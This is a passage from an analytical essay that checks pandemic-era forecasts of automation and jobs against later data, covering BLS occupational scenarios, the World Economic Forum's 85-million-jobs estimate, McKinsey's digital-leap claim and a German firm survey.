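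Avoiding infection was a reason to use self-checkout in 2020. By 2021 retailers had another reason, because they could not fill jobs at their usual wages. The pandemic also caused this hiring problem, but BLS had not included it in either scenario. It is impossible to tell from machine counts how many installations were due to each motive and how many stores had planned anyway.

In 2024 the discount chain Dollar General removed self-checkout from thousands of its stores, largely to reduce theft, and Target limited it in most of its stores to shoppers with ten items or fewer. The number of cashiers still fell by another 51,000 between 2024 and 2025, which suggests that machines were not the only cause of the decline. That loss was smaller than the average of about 82,000 a year since 2019, but nearly twice the baseline rate. BLS projected that cashier jobs would fall 9.9% over 2024–34, and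 a year later it projected a smaller fall of 6.5% over 2025–35.

BLS's projections for retail employment as a whole were wrong in the other direction. In September 2021, with more data on the pandemic, BLS lowered its projection for the sector to 14.3 million jobs in 2030, below even the strong scenario. The sector had 15.4 million jobs in 2025, and BLS now expects almost the same number in 2035. The revision moved the projection further from what happened, probably because shops were still short of staff and customers when BLS collected the data.

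### Restaurants with more customers and fewer waiters

BLS expected restaurants to lose jobs mainly because people would spend less in them, but demand soon recovered. The yearly changes in BLS's *Food Services and Drinking Places* imply that output fell by 18% in 2020, regained its 2019 level in 2021 and was 13% above it by 2023. BLS is very unlikely to have expected demand to grow that fast, since its baseline projected that restaurant employment would grow by 7% over the whole decade.

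The number of jobs still came out below the baseline, because restaurants served more food with slightly less labour. BLS had also allowed for this, since it thought that customers might keep ordering takeaway and delivery, so restaurants would need fewer dining-room staff. Goolsbee and his colleagues later found the same explanation for the rise in restaurant productivity. BLS was broadly right about how takeaway would affect staffing, but it wrongly assumed that spending would also fall.

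The same figures give little support to the idea that machines replaced the staff. Restaurants used about 5% more capital, such as buildings and equipment, in 2023 than in 2019, while their output grew much more. Ordering kiosks and apps are cheap, however, so they could replace order-takers without adding much to total capital. Inputs of all kinds rose by 12%. Because labour fell by about 1% and capital rose by only about 5%, purchases from other firms, which include food, packaging and services, must have risen by more than 12%. Restaurants may have bought in more of the work, for example as ready-prepared food or delivery.

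BLS's *Waiters and Waitresses* lists both self-service kiosks and carryout as limits on future demand for waiters, but does not say which matters more. Patric Molgaard, a forecaster quoted on the *Restaurant Servers* page of the forecasting site Metaculus, doubts that machines will cut jobs, noting that self-service restaurants have existed for a long time while food service employment has kept growing. Since 2019, employment has grown in the industry as a whole, but not among waiters.

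BLS expected employment to fall more for hosts than for waiters, because there would be fewer guests to seat. But BLS's *Food and Beverage Serving and Related Workers* lists taking and preparing to-go orders among a host's duties. Takeaway may therefore have given hosts new work while reducing the need to seat guests, though nobody has measured this.

### Hotels, offices and airlines

BLS most clearly overestimated the effect of new technology for hotel desk clerks. Its strong scenario projected that check-in kiosks, phones that open room doors, and reduced travel would cut their number by 22%. By September 2021, BLS had studied how slowly hotels were adopting this equipment and which of a clerk's duties it could not do. It raised its 2030 projection back to 257,300, almost the same as its old baseline. O\*NET's *National Employment Trends* gives 264,200 desk clerks in 2024 and a projected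 274,000 in 2034.

In its strong scenario, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) thought that online booking, automated check-in and medical appointments by video could cut the number of receptionists by 10% by 2029. The number had already fallen by about 14% by 2025. Weak demand from employers is an unlikely reason, at least in health care, because BLS reports that private health care and social assistance grew by 25.5% between 2015 and 2025. Software is therefore a good candidate for the cause, but BLS's figures do not show how much of receptionists' work it took over or whether the pandemic sped this up.

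BLS's assumptions about travel and telework also gave poor results for several industries:

- Airlines employed about 503,000 people in 2019. BLS expected fewer business trips to leave them with between 501,000 and 517,000 in 2029, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 570,100 in 2025, well above even the baseline level for 2029.
- Computer systems design was supposed to gain from telework. It had 2.40 million jobs in 2025, when the baseline line would have given it 2.55 million.
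- Scientific research and development employed 857,000 people in 2025, more than the 748,300 that the strong scenario gave it for 2029.

Research grew, as BLS expected, but by so much that demand for work on infectious disease can hardly be the only reason. Judging by airline employment, leisure travel or something else BLS did not foresee seems to have more than made up for any lost business trips.

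In September 2021 BLS still expected kiosks and online booking to cut the number of travel and ticket clerks to 114,700 by 2030, despite the airlines' growth. That projection was close to the moderate scenario, as was its projection of 652,300 bartenders.

### How accurate BLS usually is

A gap of a few per cent between a projection and the outcome could be due to the pandemic or to ordinary error. BLS has evaluated its 2014–24 projections, which it made without anticipating a pandemic, so they give a sense of the usual size of its errors.

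BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* found that the bureau correctly projected the direction of employment change for 86% of occupational groups. That is only slightly better than predicting growth for every group, which would have been right for 82% because only four of the 22 groups shrank.

A harder test is whether BLS put the right share of jobs in each occupation. For every occupation, BLS took the difference between its projected share of all jobs, $\hat{s}_o$, and the actual share, $s_o$, then added up the differences without regard to sign:

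$$D = \sum_o |\hat{s}_o - s_o|.$$

BLS's errors for detailed occupations totaled 19.6 percentage points, only 7% less than the 21.1 points from a naive forecast in which every occupation keeps its 2014 share.

Half of this total is the share of jobs placed in the wrong occupation, because each misplaced job is counted twice, once as missing from one occupation and once as extra in another. BLS misplaced 9.8% of jobs and the naive forecast misplaced 10.6%, or about 16.7 million and 17.9 million of the 170 million jobs in 2024. The bureau's research on technology, spending and staffing therefore put about 1.3 million more jobs in the right occupation. BLS beat the naive forecast in 475 detailed occupations and lost in 345, so it won 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

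BLS's advantage over the naive forecast was larger for the 22 broad occupational groups, where its error was 9.6 and the naive forecast's was 11.5. BLS did much better for factory and office workers. In food preparation and serving, the subject of some of the pandemic scenarios' boldest projections, the two errors were the same to two decimal places.

The errors in BLS's industry projections were about as large as the pandemic effects it was trying to estimate. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* shows that the bureau projected 16.1 million retail jobs for 2024, 3.8% more than the actual 15.5 million. It underestimated employment in leisure and hospitality, which includes restaurants and hotels, by 6.9%, while a simple extrapolation would have been off by 5.5%. The moderate scenario differs from the baseline by only 2% for retail and 6% for restaurants. Employment close to either projection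 is therefore weak evidence of whether the pandemic mattered to an industry.

The gaps of 10% to 16% for cashiers, waiters and receptionists after only six years are harder to dismiss, but they do not prove that the pandemic was the cause. *Employment Projections* (2026) explains that BLS assumes technology will advance at its historical pace, so self-checkout or booking software that spread faster than before would produce the same gaps even without the pandemic.

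### The marks

The scenarios were partly right. Employment of cashiers, waiters and receptionists fell at least as fast as in the strong scenario, while employment in retail and of hosts and hotel clerks stayed close to the pre-pandemic projection.

BLS gave figures only for 2029, so the timing cannot be scored before then. The numbers of cashiers and waiters have fallen ahead of schedule, but BLS now expects the number of waiters to grow by 2% between 2025 and 2035, so the early fall may not lead to a larger one.

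BLS was partly right about the causes. Takeaway and online orders, which it named, reduced the work of waiters and cashiers, and the pandemic increased both. But the predicted fall in restaurant spending did not happen, airline jobs grew, hotels mostly kept their clerks, and self-checkout was already spreading before the pandemic.

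## The World Economic Forum's forecast of 85 million displaced jobs by 2025

The most widely quoted forecast of 2020 is much harder to check than the BLS forecast, which gave a number for each occupation that anyone can compare with a later count. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, published it that October in the *Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020). The Forum estimated that by 2025 a new division of labour between people and machines might displace 85 million jobs and create 97 million. It was less cautious in its press release, *Recession and Automation Changes Our Future of Work* (2020), where it wrote that automation "will disrupt 85 million jobs". The Forum also expected machines to do as much work as people by 2025, and found that half of employers planned to speed up automation.

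### From 291 companies to 85 million jobs

Between January and September 2020 the Forum collected answers from 291 companies with 7.7 million employees. It reached them through its partners and local institutes, and aimed for firms with at least 100 staff. About half of the respondents worked in human resources. Companies estimated what share of their staff worked in roles that were becoming redundant and what share in emerging ones, both at the time and a few years ahead. On average they expected redundant roles to fall from 15.4% of staff to 9%, and emerging roles to grow from 7.8% to 13.5%.

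Those changes, of 6.4 and 5.7 percentage points, would mean about 493,000 jobs lost and 439,000 gained among the companies' 7.7 million employees. The surveyed employers therefore expected a net loss of jobs, while the headline forecast was a net gain of 12 million.

The Forum did not explain the step in between, but it had done so two years earlier, in a footnote to the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018). It took estimates of employment outside farming from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, for the first and last years of the forecast. It kept the part that belonged to large firms and multiplied by the survey's shares. If it did the same in 2020, then

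$$D = r_0 W_0 - r_1 W_1, \qquad N = e_1 W_1 - e_0 W_0.$$

$D$ is the number of jobs displaced and $N$ the number created. $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the total workforce in 2020 and 2025, $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the shares of redundant roles in those years, and $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the shares of emerging roles. The four percentages and two headline numbers imply a workforce of about 1.47 billion people in 2020 and 1.57 billion in 2025. Redundant roles fall from 226 million to 141 million, a loss of 85 million, and emerging roles grow from 114 million to 211 million, a gain of 97 million.

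The net gain depends on the assumption that the workforce would grow by nearly 7%. With no growth, the same survey answers give a net loss, with 94 million jobs displaced and 84 million created. Displacement and creation balance when the workforce grows by about 3%. This would explain why the Forum wrote in the preface that job creation would outpace destruction, which is true of the scaled-up numbers, but wrote in the conclusion that creation was "starting to lag behind", which is true of the survey's percentages.

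The forecast depends as much on the size of the workforce as on its growth. The Forum applied it to medium and large businesses in 26 countries, and 1.47 billion seems high for the number of people they employ. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) cited an ILO estimate of roughly 1.7 billion workers worldwide, or 3.3 billion including informal work. That edition used a much smaller base of 673 million workers, for whom the Forum had usable data. On that base, without growth, the 2020 survey answers would have produced 43 million displaced jobs.

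The table compares the four editions. The 2018 and 2020 workforce sizes come from solving the equations above. The 2018 figure is approximate because the Forum rounded its shares to whole percentages. The last row uses the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), which equated its 170 million new jobs with 14% of total employment at the time.

| Edition | Period | Displaced | Created | Workforce behind the figures |
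|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2018–22 | 75 million | 133 million | about 1.0 billion |
| 2020 | 2020–25 | 85 million | 97 million | about 1.5 billion |
| 2023 | 2023–27 | 83 million | 69 million | 673 million |
| 2025 | 2025–30 | 92 million | 170 million | about 1.2 billion |

Employers surveyed in 2020 expected redundant roles to shrink by 6.4 percentage points as a share of their workforce, compared with 10 points in the 2018 survey, yet the Forum presented the 2020 figures as evidence that job destruction was accelerating. Applied to the 2018 workforce, the 2020 share would have given fewer than 60 million displaced jobs. The headline number rose because the Forum multiplied the smaller share by a larger workforce.

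Scaling up also assumes that the 291 companies surveyed are representative of all others. Each employee in the survey represented about 190 others, and the companies were not a random sample. It also assumes that managers can predict their own staffing several years ahead, though few could predict even the next quarter that year. Finally, it attributes the entire decline in redundant roles to machines, although a company may also need fewer clerks because it has moved the work abroad or lost customers.

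### Why nobody can count the displaced jobs

Statistical agencies count how many people work in an occupation, and some also count hirings, departures and vacancies, but none counts the jobs that machines have taken over across an economy. BLS surveys "displaced workers" every two years, but it defines them as people who lost a job because their workplace closed or moved, had too little work for them or abolished their position, any of which can happen with or without a machine.

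Changes in employment figures also show only the difference between jobs created and jobs destroyed. If an occupation shrinks from 100,000 jobs to 90,000, employers may have cut 10,000 and created none, or cut 40,000 and created 30,000 others. The Forum itself warned in 2023 that small net changes can hide large reshuffles.

A displaced job does not necessarily mean an unemployed person. Companies in the 2020 survey hoped to move 46% of displaced workers into other jobs within the firm. That would be 39 million of the 85 million, and they would not be counted as unemployed.

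Almost any outcome is compatible with the forecast. A boom could be explained by the arrival of the 97 million new jobs, and a slump by the 85 million losses coming first. The Forum could have made the forecast checkable by returning to the same companies in 2025 and asking what share of their staff still worked in the roles they had called redundant. In later editions of the report, it asked about the following years instead.

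Such numbers also change meaning as people repeat them. The Forum wrote in 2020 that nearly 2.6 million American jobs "were displaced over a span of a decade", citing Ding and Saenz Molina. Their figure covered only January to August 2020, so the Forum seems to have presented eight months of lockdown job losses as a decade of losses to automation.

### The 2018 forecast for 2022

The 2018 edition, based on 313 companies together employing more than 15 million people, forecast that 75 million jobs would be displaced and 133 million created by 2022. Those totals cannot be checked either, for the same reasons, but the shares they were based on can be compared with what employers told the Forum two years later.

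In 2018, companies surveyed by the Forum classed 31% of their staff as working in declining roles and 16% in emerging ones, and expected those shares to be 21% and 27% by 2022. At a steady pace, they would have been about 26% and 21% in 2020, but the companies surveyed that year reported 15.4% and 7.8%. Emerging roles cannot plausibly have halved in two years while the Forum was describing surging demand for them, so the companies surveyed, or their idea of an emerging role, must have changed. The 2020 forecast for emerging roles in 2025 was 13.5%, below the 16% reported in 2018.

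The method had therefore already failed its only available test when the pandemic forecast appeared. The Forum's shares are too unstable to multiply by a billion workers, though the 2018 employers may have been right about their own firms.

### Machines and people at parity

The claim that machines would match people's working hours by 2025 can be scored because the Forum kept asking companies how they divided the work. For the 2018 edition, the World Economic Forum's *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018) put the machines' share at 29%, and WRAL TechWire reported a forecast of 52% for 2025. The comparable figures for 2020 and 2023 come from the Forum's own review, and those for 2025 come from a summary, *WEF Future of Jobs Report 2025 Highlights*.

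| Edition | Machines' share at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 52% by 2025 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |
| 2025 | 22% mainly technology, 30% combined | 34% mainly technology, 33% combined, by 2030 |

The 2020 edition, published during the pandemic, forecast less automation by 2025 than the 2018 edition had. After the lockdowns, employers expected machines' share of work to rise by 14 percentage points in five years, compared with the 23 points in seven years they had expected in 2018. The Forum nevertheless wrote that its 2018 finding of parity between humans and machines "continues to hold".

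A steady rise from 33% in 2020 to 47% in 2025 would have put machines' share of tasks at about 41% in 2023. It was 34%. The Forum acknowledged the miss and called the increase negligible. It explained that it had published the 2020 edition during lockdowns, "when expectations for increasing automation were high".

The 2025 figures need more care because the question changed. Earlier editions divided all work between people and machines. For the 2023 edition, the Forum asked what proportion of the time spent on a task could not be automated and so fell to people, with the rest left to machines. In 2025 it added a middle category and asked which tasks were the work of "predominantly people, predominantly technology, or a combination of both". Companies assigned 47% of tasks to people, 22% to technology and 30% to a combination. Splitting the combined tasks equally would give machines about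 37%. Machines would have to do more than nine-tenths of the combined work for the two shares to be equal.

Even on the equal split, the forecast of 47% was ten points too high, while a naive forecast of no change since 2020 would have been about four points too low. All of these shares are managers' impressions, and it is unclear how to count a machine's hours, since software that reconciles a ledger in two seconds may replace a day of a clerk's time. The 2020 forecast may also have been closer than it looks, because it concerned the tasks that existed that year. People may since have taken on new tasks while machines took over old ones, and the later surveys would miss that.

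### Plans to speed up automation

The claim that half of employers would speed up automation came from a question about how companies planned to respond to COVID-19. In the chart of answers, 84% planned to speed up the digitalisation of work, with video conferencing as an example, 83% to offer more remote work, and 50% to "accelerate automation of tasks". In the text, the Forum described the 84% as speeding up the automation of their work processes and the 50% as speeding up the automation of jobs, so a company that had bought a video-calling licence could be described as automating.

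These were stated plans, which managers can easily abandon. The survey also recorded no earlier rate of automation against which to measure an acceleration. Nobody has gone back to the 291 companies to ask what they installed.

Employers' later answers suggest that such plans are a poor guide to the pace of adoption. According to the World Economic Forum, 80% of employers surveyed in 2023 planned to accelerate automation over the next few years, as did 73% in 2025. These figures are only roughly comparable with the 50% because the question was no longer tied to the pandemic. But if so many firms had been speeding up since 2020, the machines' share of work should have risen by more than the one point it did by 2023.

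The share of companies expecting to cut staff did not rise with the pandemic either. In 2018, 50% of companies expected automation to reduce their full-time workforce. In 2020, 43% expected to cut staff because of technology, and 34% expected to hire because of it.

### The roles on the lists

The Forum also named 20 roles in growing demand and 20 in shrinking demand. This is the part of the forecast that can be checked against official employment data, at least for the United States.

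Data entry clerks, secretaries, and bookkeeping and payroll clerks topped the Forum's list of shrinking roles. The Forum acknowledged that these roles were largely the same as in 2018, and it reprinted Ding and Saenz Molina's chart of the occupations that had declined most from 2007 to 2018, which included data entry keyers, payroll clerks and executive secretaries. Simply assuming that past declines would continue would have produced much the same list. Occupations at high risk of automation, including these, lagged behind others between 2019 and 2024. Receptionists, who probably belong under the list's "client information and customer service workers", lost 14% of their jobs by 2025.

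The list missed some of the largest losses. It included door-to-door salespeople and street vendors but left out cashiers and waiters, who together lost about 825,000 American jobs from 2019 to 2025. One reason may be that the survey grouped retail and restaurants into one of its 15 industries. The list also included stock-keeping clerks, although BLS expects their closest American equivalent, stockers and order fillers, to grow in number.

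Cashiers joined the list of fastest-declining roles in the 2023 edition, after most of the job losses had happened. Employers then expected demand for cashiers and ticket clerks to fall by 25% to 35% by 2027. Even a 25% drop would mean about 200,000 fewer American cashier jobs a year, but the actual loss between 2024 and 2025 was 51,000.

The growing roles are harder to check because the Forum added its own titles to the official classification, and no government counts "digital transformation specialists" or "Internet of Things specialists" as occupations. Software developers were also on the list, and computer systems design, an industry that employs many of them, had about 6% fewer American jobs in 2025 than the pre-pandemic projection implied.

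Two roles, business administration managers and machinery repairers, appear on both lists. This can happen when companies disagree, and large occupations tend to be named as both growing and shrinking. In 2023 almost as many employers expected to need fewer repairers as expected to need more, yet the Forum calculated that there would be 1.9 million more repairer jobs. The number of companies that name a role is therefore a poor guide to how many people will work in it.

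### The case for asking employers

In 2018, the Forum defended its focus on large employers' plans for the next few years, when most forecasts of automation looked ten to thirty years ahead. Large employers decide whom to hire and which machines to buy, and their choices influence suppliers and smaller firms. The Forum described the results as trends emerging from companies' decisions, "not foregone conclusions."

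The survey has predicted fairly well which occupations would grow and which would shrink. All four editions from 2016 to 2023 forecast growth for data analysts and AI specialists and decline for data entry clerks, secretaries and bookkeepers. Economists can use the survey to learn which office tasks managers regard as replaceable, although they could learn many of the same things from past employment trends.

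The Forum also repeated its survey, which left a record of how expectations changed. Most consultancies and commentators who forecast a leap in automation in 2020 never published a later figure that could contradict them. Like the Forum's survey, the executive survey behind McKinsey's claim of a technological leap relied on managers' own accounts of their firms, which is a basic weakness of both.

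The forecast's problem was that it turned employers' expectations about the direction of change into a total number of jobs. A statement that most large employers expected to need fewer clerks would have been informative and roughly correct. To reach 85 million, the Forum added an ILO workforce estimate and a growth assumption, neither of which readers could see. By 2023 it was publishing the base for its totals and warning that the result was "subject to a high degree of uncertainty".

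### The marks

| Claim | Outcome | Timing | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million jobs displaced, 97 million created | cannot be scored | cannot be scored | cannot be scored |
| Machines do as much work as people | failed | failed | failed |
| Half of employers speed up automation | cannot be scored | cannot be scored | cannot be scored |
| The listed roles shrink or grow | partly held | partly held | failed |

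The headline forecast gets no mark for timing because there is no count of displaced jobs to check it against. For the same reason, it doesn't matter that the questionnaire covered changes up to 2024 while the Forum announced the result for 2025. Only 24% of the companies had answered by 23 March 2020, so most replies came during the pandemic. But companies were never asked what they would have planned without the pandemic, so the survey can't show how much it changed their plans. The forecast of which roles would shrink fails on cause because most of those roles were already on the Forum's list in 2018.

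## McKinsey's claim of a leap in technology adoption, against German firm data

The consultancy McKinsey wrote in May 2020, in *The COVID-19 recovery will be digital*, that consumers and businesses had already "vaulted five years forward" in digital adoption in about eight weeks. Its examples were banks selling remotely, grocers turning to delivery, doctors seeing patients by video, and manufacturers planning "lights out" factories, which run without people on the floor. The article does not explain how McKinsey arrived at the five-year figure.

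In October McKinsey said that companies' digital dealings with customers were three years ahead of their old pace, and their digital products seven years ahead. It also said that American online shopping had seen "10 years' growth in 3 months".

### How McKinsey counted the years

The October figures came from an online survey in July 2020 of 899 senior executives and managers, according to CRN's *COVID-19 Accelerating Digital Transformation*. In McKinsey's *Digital fast-forward*, the average share of customer interactions that were digital is 20% in June 2017, 20% in May 2018, 36% in December 2019 and 58% in July 2020. McKinsey compared the last jump with the average yearly rise from 2017 to 2019. Its published results fit the formula

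$$\text{years ahead} = \frac{s_{2020} - s_{2019}}{(s_{2019} - s_{2017})/2},$$

where $s$ is the share in each year. The share had risen by 16 percentage points in two years, or 8 a year, and then rose by 22 points in seven months. Dividing 22 by 8 gives 2.75, which McKinsey rounded to three years. The formula also gives McKinsey's rounded answers for Asia-Pacific (four years), Europe (three) and North America (three).

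The result depends heavily on the starting year. The share did not move between 2017 and 2018, so all of the earlier growth came after May 2018. If the baseline started in 2018, growth would be 16 points a year and the pandemic's jump would equal less than a year and a half of growth. The seven-year figure for digital products is just as sensitive to the starting year. In CRN's data, the share of products that were digital was 28% in 2018, 35% in 2019 and 55% in July 2020. At the 2018–19 pace, that 20-point rise is about three years of growth. The formula also converts the same jump into more years when earlier growth was slower.

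Companies were three years ahead of the old trend in July 2020, but McKinsey's survey ended too early to show whether they stayed ahead. At 8 points a year, the old trend would have reached 58% by the autumn of 2022. If companies made no further progress until then, the whole jump was adoption that would have happened by then anyway.

Data on online shopping cover a longer period. McKinsey said that online shopping's share of American retail had risen from 17% to 33% in two months, when earlier forecasts had put it at 24% by 2024. The official share was far lower, presumably because it covers more of retail, so only proportional changes are comparable. McKinsey's share nearly doubled, whereas the official share rose by a little over a third in 2020 and was about 50% higher in 2024 than in 2019. The earlier forecasts had implied a rise of about 40% by 2024. Online shopping therefore ended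 up slightly ahead of pre-pandemic forecasts, but nowhere near ten years ahead.

### Two hypotheses about German firms

McKinsey's customer figures are weak evidence about the equipment inside firms. Arntz, Böhm and colleagues (2025) studied that equipment directly in *Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Times of Crisis*. Between October 2021 and July 2022, interviewers telephoned managers at 3,003 German workplaces, a random sample designed to represent the whole country. Arntz and colleagues then linked the answers to the employees' social-insurance records.

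They tested two hypotheses, which could both be true. The first, the crisis push, is that the pandemic sped up technology adoption overall. If so, many firms should say that the pandemic prompted their most important investments, those investments should noticeably modernise their equipment, and firms that made them should plan more. The second, the crisis shift, is that the pandemic redirected adoption towards remote work. If so, firms should have bought tools for working at a distance, mostly as small additions, and those tools should have helped them keep operating.

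Arntz and colleagues sorted equipment into three levels. Manual technology includes telephones, copiers and hand-controlled drills. Digital technology includes personal computers, electronic checkouts and ordinary industrial robots. Frontier technology controls itself and is fully integrated into the firm's central IT system. Examples include cloud computing, chatbots, predictive maintenance and "smart" robots that process data as they work. Before the pandemic, firms classed only about 4% of their office equipment as frontier.

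The interviewers asked each manager to name the firm's most important frontier investment since 2016. If the firm had made it in March 2020 or later, they asked whether the pandemic was the reason, to separate investments prompted by the virus from those that merely coincided with it. They then asked about a further investment in the periods that the first answer had left out. A firm that installed automated marketing software in 2018 and a remote-access system in April 2020 to cope with the lockdown could therefore report the software as its main investment and the remote-access system as a secondary one due to the pandemic. Arntz and colleagues designed the follow-up questions to catch as many pandemic investments as possible, so the test favored the push hypothesis.

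### What the firms had done

The survey covered about 3.5 years before the pandemic and 2.1 years during it, so the shares of firms need to be converted to yearly rates. The table shows the published rates for main investments and rates calculated from the same data for any reported investment, main or secondary.

| Share of firms investing, per year | Before the pandemic | During it |
|---|---|---|
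| Office, main investment | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Office, any investment | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Production, main investment | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Production, any investment | 3.3% | 1.8% |

The rate of main investments fell by nearly half in office technology and by more than four-fifths in production technology. Firms attributed only half of their main office investments during the pandemic to the pandemic itself. Including secondary investments, only 10.1% of firms reported any office investment due to the pandemic. The figure for production equipment was practically zero, which counts against McKinsey's claim about "lights out" factories.

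The second row shows that just as many firms a year invested in office technology as before, so the slowdown there must lie in how much each investment changed a firm's equipment. Arntz and colleagues estimated this by comparing firms of similar size, industry, region, workforce and earlier technology. A main investment was associated with a rise of 14 percentage points in the share of a firm's office equipment at the frontier. For a secondary investment, the rise was less than one point and indistinguishable from zero.

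Most pandemic investments were secondary. Across all office investments, those made before the pandemic raised the frontier share by 12.5 points and those made because of it by 5.0 points. The 5.0 figure probably overstates the pandemic's effect, because some of that progress would have happened anyway. Among the firms that Arntz and colleagues had also interviewed in 2016, those that later invested because of the pandemic had already been planning increases about 7 points larger than other firms had.

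### How much investment was lost

The 10.1% of firms that invested because of the pandemic gained 5.0 points, which averages out to 0.51 points across all firms. Arntz and colleagues treat this as the most that the pandemic can have added. The figure leaves out projects that firms cancelled, which the interviewers did not ask about. To estimate those, Arntz and colleagues built two counterfactuals for 2020–22.

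One extends the pace of investment before the pandemic. Investments from 2016 to early 2020 added 3.20 points to the average firm's frontier share over 3.54 years. At that pace, the next 2.11 years should have added

$$\frac{3.20}{3.54} \times 2.11 \approx 1.91 \text{ points}.$$

Investments during the pandemic, whatever their motive, added only 0.64 points to the average frontier share. The shortfall of 1.28 points equals 1.4 years of investment at the old pace of about 0.90 points a year. The share rose by 3.0 points over the whole period and would have risen by 4.3, or 43% more, without the slowdown. Arntz and colleagues describe the difference as nearly 50%.

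The other counterfactual uses firms' 2016 forecasts for the next five years. Firms expected to raise their frontier share by 5.64 points, including 2.11 points during the pandemic period. By this measure, the loss was 1.48 points.

Managers' plans were a poor guide to automation in the World Economic Forum's surveys, so the German firms' plans need checking too. For the years before the pandemic, those plans implied a rise of 3.53 points in the frontier share, close to the 3.20 points that investment added. But without investment, a firm's frontier share fell by an estimated 0.84 points on average, so firms were behind their plans even before the virus. The counterfactual based on past investment is therefore safer than the one based on plans, and it also gives a smaller loss.

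The firms also did not expect to make up the loss. In 2022 they planned to raise their frontier share by 5.7 points over the next five years, about as much as they had planned in 2016. Firms that had invested before the pandemic planned an extra 8.8 points, while those that had invested because of it planned no more than firms that had not. The exception was the 3.7% of firms whose main investment was due to the pandemic, which planned about 8 points more but were too few to change the total.

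### How far to trust the German result

The largest weakness is that managers interviewed in 2022 had to recall their equipment in 2016. At 388 of the firms, which had answered the same question in 2016, the frontier share rose by 2.4 points when measured against the managers' recollections but fell by 2.4 points when measured against the original answers. One likely reason is that equipment that seemed advanced in 2016 no longer did six years later. The two measures differ by almost five points, several times the estimated loss of 1.28.

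The 1.4-year figure is therefore much less exact than it looks. The finding that production investment fell does not depend on these shares, because it is based on whether and when firms invested. Forgetting would also tend to hide a slowdown, because people usually forget older purchases more often than recent ones.

Attributing the slowdown to the pandemic is harder. Firms hit harder by it, on measures such as forced closure, lost demand and local hospital admissions, were no less likely to invest than other firms. Arntz and colleagues infer that the virus was a shock to the whole economy, mainly through uncertainty and weak demand. But without a difference between these firms, the evidence that the pandemic caused the slowdown is its timing, and some other change around 2020 could have contributed.

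The survey also covers only Germany and stops in mid-2022, just as energy prices and the war in Ukraine were giving firms new reasons to wait. It can't show whether firms elsewhere slowed down as much, or whether German firms caught up later. It is still strong evidence against a push in Germany by then, since the pandemic's estimated effect is only half a point even in the most favourable calculation.

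### Remote work and the shift in investment

Arntz and colleagues also asked managers what each technology was for. They had ChatGPT describe the 2,526 office technologies that managers named, sorted some by hand, and trained a program to sort the rest. Remote-work equipment and tools for communication and collaboration made up slightly more than 10% of investments before the pandemic, but more than half of the investments due to the pandemic.

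Technologies that could have changed a business more deeply did not gain in the same way. Cloud computing and online selling made up a slightly smaller share of the investments firms made because of the pandemic than of earlier ones. Data analysis and software for management, design and planning together fell from more than 15% of investments before the pandemic to almost none of those made because of it.

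The tools did what firms bought them for. At firms that invested because of the pandemic, the share of employees working from home rose by about 21 points more than at similar firms; the average rise was 15 points. These firms also put fewer staff on short-time work, the German scheme that subsidises wages when employers cut hours. Their share of staff on the scheme was 5 to 7 points lower, and the average firm had 11% of its staff on it. This difference is no longer statistically significant once the comparison allows for how hard the pandemic hit each firm. Better-run firms may also have been more likely both to invest and to keep people working, so the differences cannot all be attributed to the tools.

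Inventors also shifted toward remote-work technologies. For *COVID-19 Shifted Patent Applications toward Technologies that Support Working from Home*, Bloom, Davis and Zhestkova (2021) searched the text of US patent applications for terms such as video conferencing and telecommuting. The share containing such terms more than doubled between January and September 2020. An early version of the study, summarised by Chicago Booth, put the share at 0.53% in January and 1.07% in July.

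The rise has mostly lasted. Davis, Bloom and Codreanu (2026), in *Demand-Driven Technical Change*, repeated the exercise with 5.6 million applications. They counted an application as supporting work from home if it contained at least one of 49 terms, according to NBER's *The COVID-19 Pandemic and Innovation in Remote Work Technologies*. The share of such applications rose by about two-thirds within three years and was still about 50% above its old level after five. The gain came overwhelmingly from US corporations and was mostly in telecommunications, such as video conferencing and speech recognition.

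This is good evidence for a lasting shift, but it doesn't bear on the push, because a rising share measures what inventors worked on rather than how much they invented. Even at its 2020 peak, remote work appeared in only about one application in a hundred.

### Why other surveys found a push

Three other surveys of firms seem to contradict the German result. In all three, large shares of firms reported new technology during the pandemic, and one research team called it a "pandemic push". The table shows what each team counted and what it compared the count with.

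| Survey | Country and date | What counted | Main result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barth and colleagues | Norway, November 2020 | Digital tools other than video meetings, automation, robots | 41% adopted because of the pandemic, 38% postponed | None |
| Gathmann and colleagues | Germany, February 2021 | Laptops, office software, remote access, security and similar | About 50% invested because of the pandemic | None |
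| Valero and colleagues | UK, July 2021 | Any new digital technology | 75% adopted since March 2020 | About 75% in the previous three years |
| Arntz and colleagues | Germany, 2021–22 | Self-controlling equipment integrated into central IT | 10.1% made an office investment because of the pandemic | Investment since 2016, and 2016 plans |

The clearest contrast is between the two German surveys. *The Pandemic Push* (Gathmann, Kagerl and colleagues, 2023) found that almost two-thirds of firms had invested in digital technology in the first year of the pandemic. The most common purchase was hardware such as laptops and cameras (59% of firms), followed by communication software (40%) and remote access (36%). The survey did not cover robots or other production equipment, and a firm that bought ten laptops for home working counted as an investor. Arntz and colleagues classed laptops as digital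 technology, one level below the frontier, so the same purchase would not count as investment in frontier technology.

The difference in definition explains most of the gap between 50% and 10%. It also makes the two results compatible, since German firms could buy many laptops and postpone larger projects. Only 29% of the firms that Gathmann and colleagues surveyed said that the pandemic had accelerated or expanded their digital investment. Just 2% said that it had slowed that investment, which conflicts with the finding of a slowdown. But managers who had just bought laptops for everyone may not have thought of software projects that never started.

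Barth, Bryson and Dale-Olsen (2022), in *Creative Disruption*, did ask about delays. They had answers from nearly 7,000 Norwegian firms, and excluded Zoom, Teams and similar programs, which most firms had adopted. They found that 41% of firms had introduced other new technology because of the pandemic and 38% had postponed it. These figures include the 21% that had done both, so 20% only introduced technology and 17% only postponed it.

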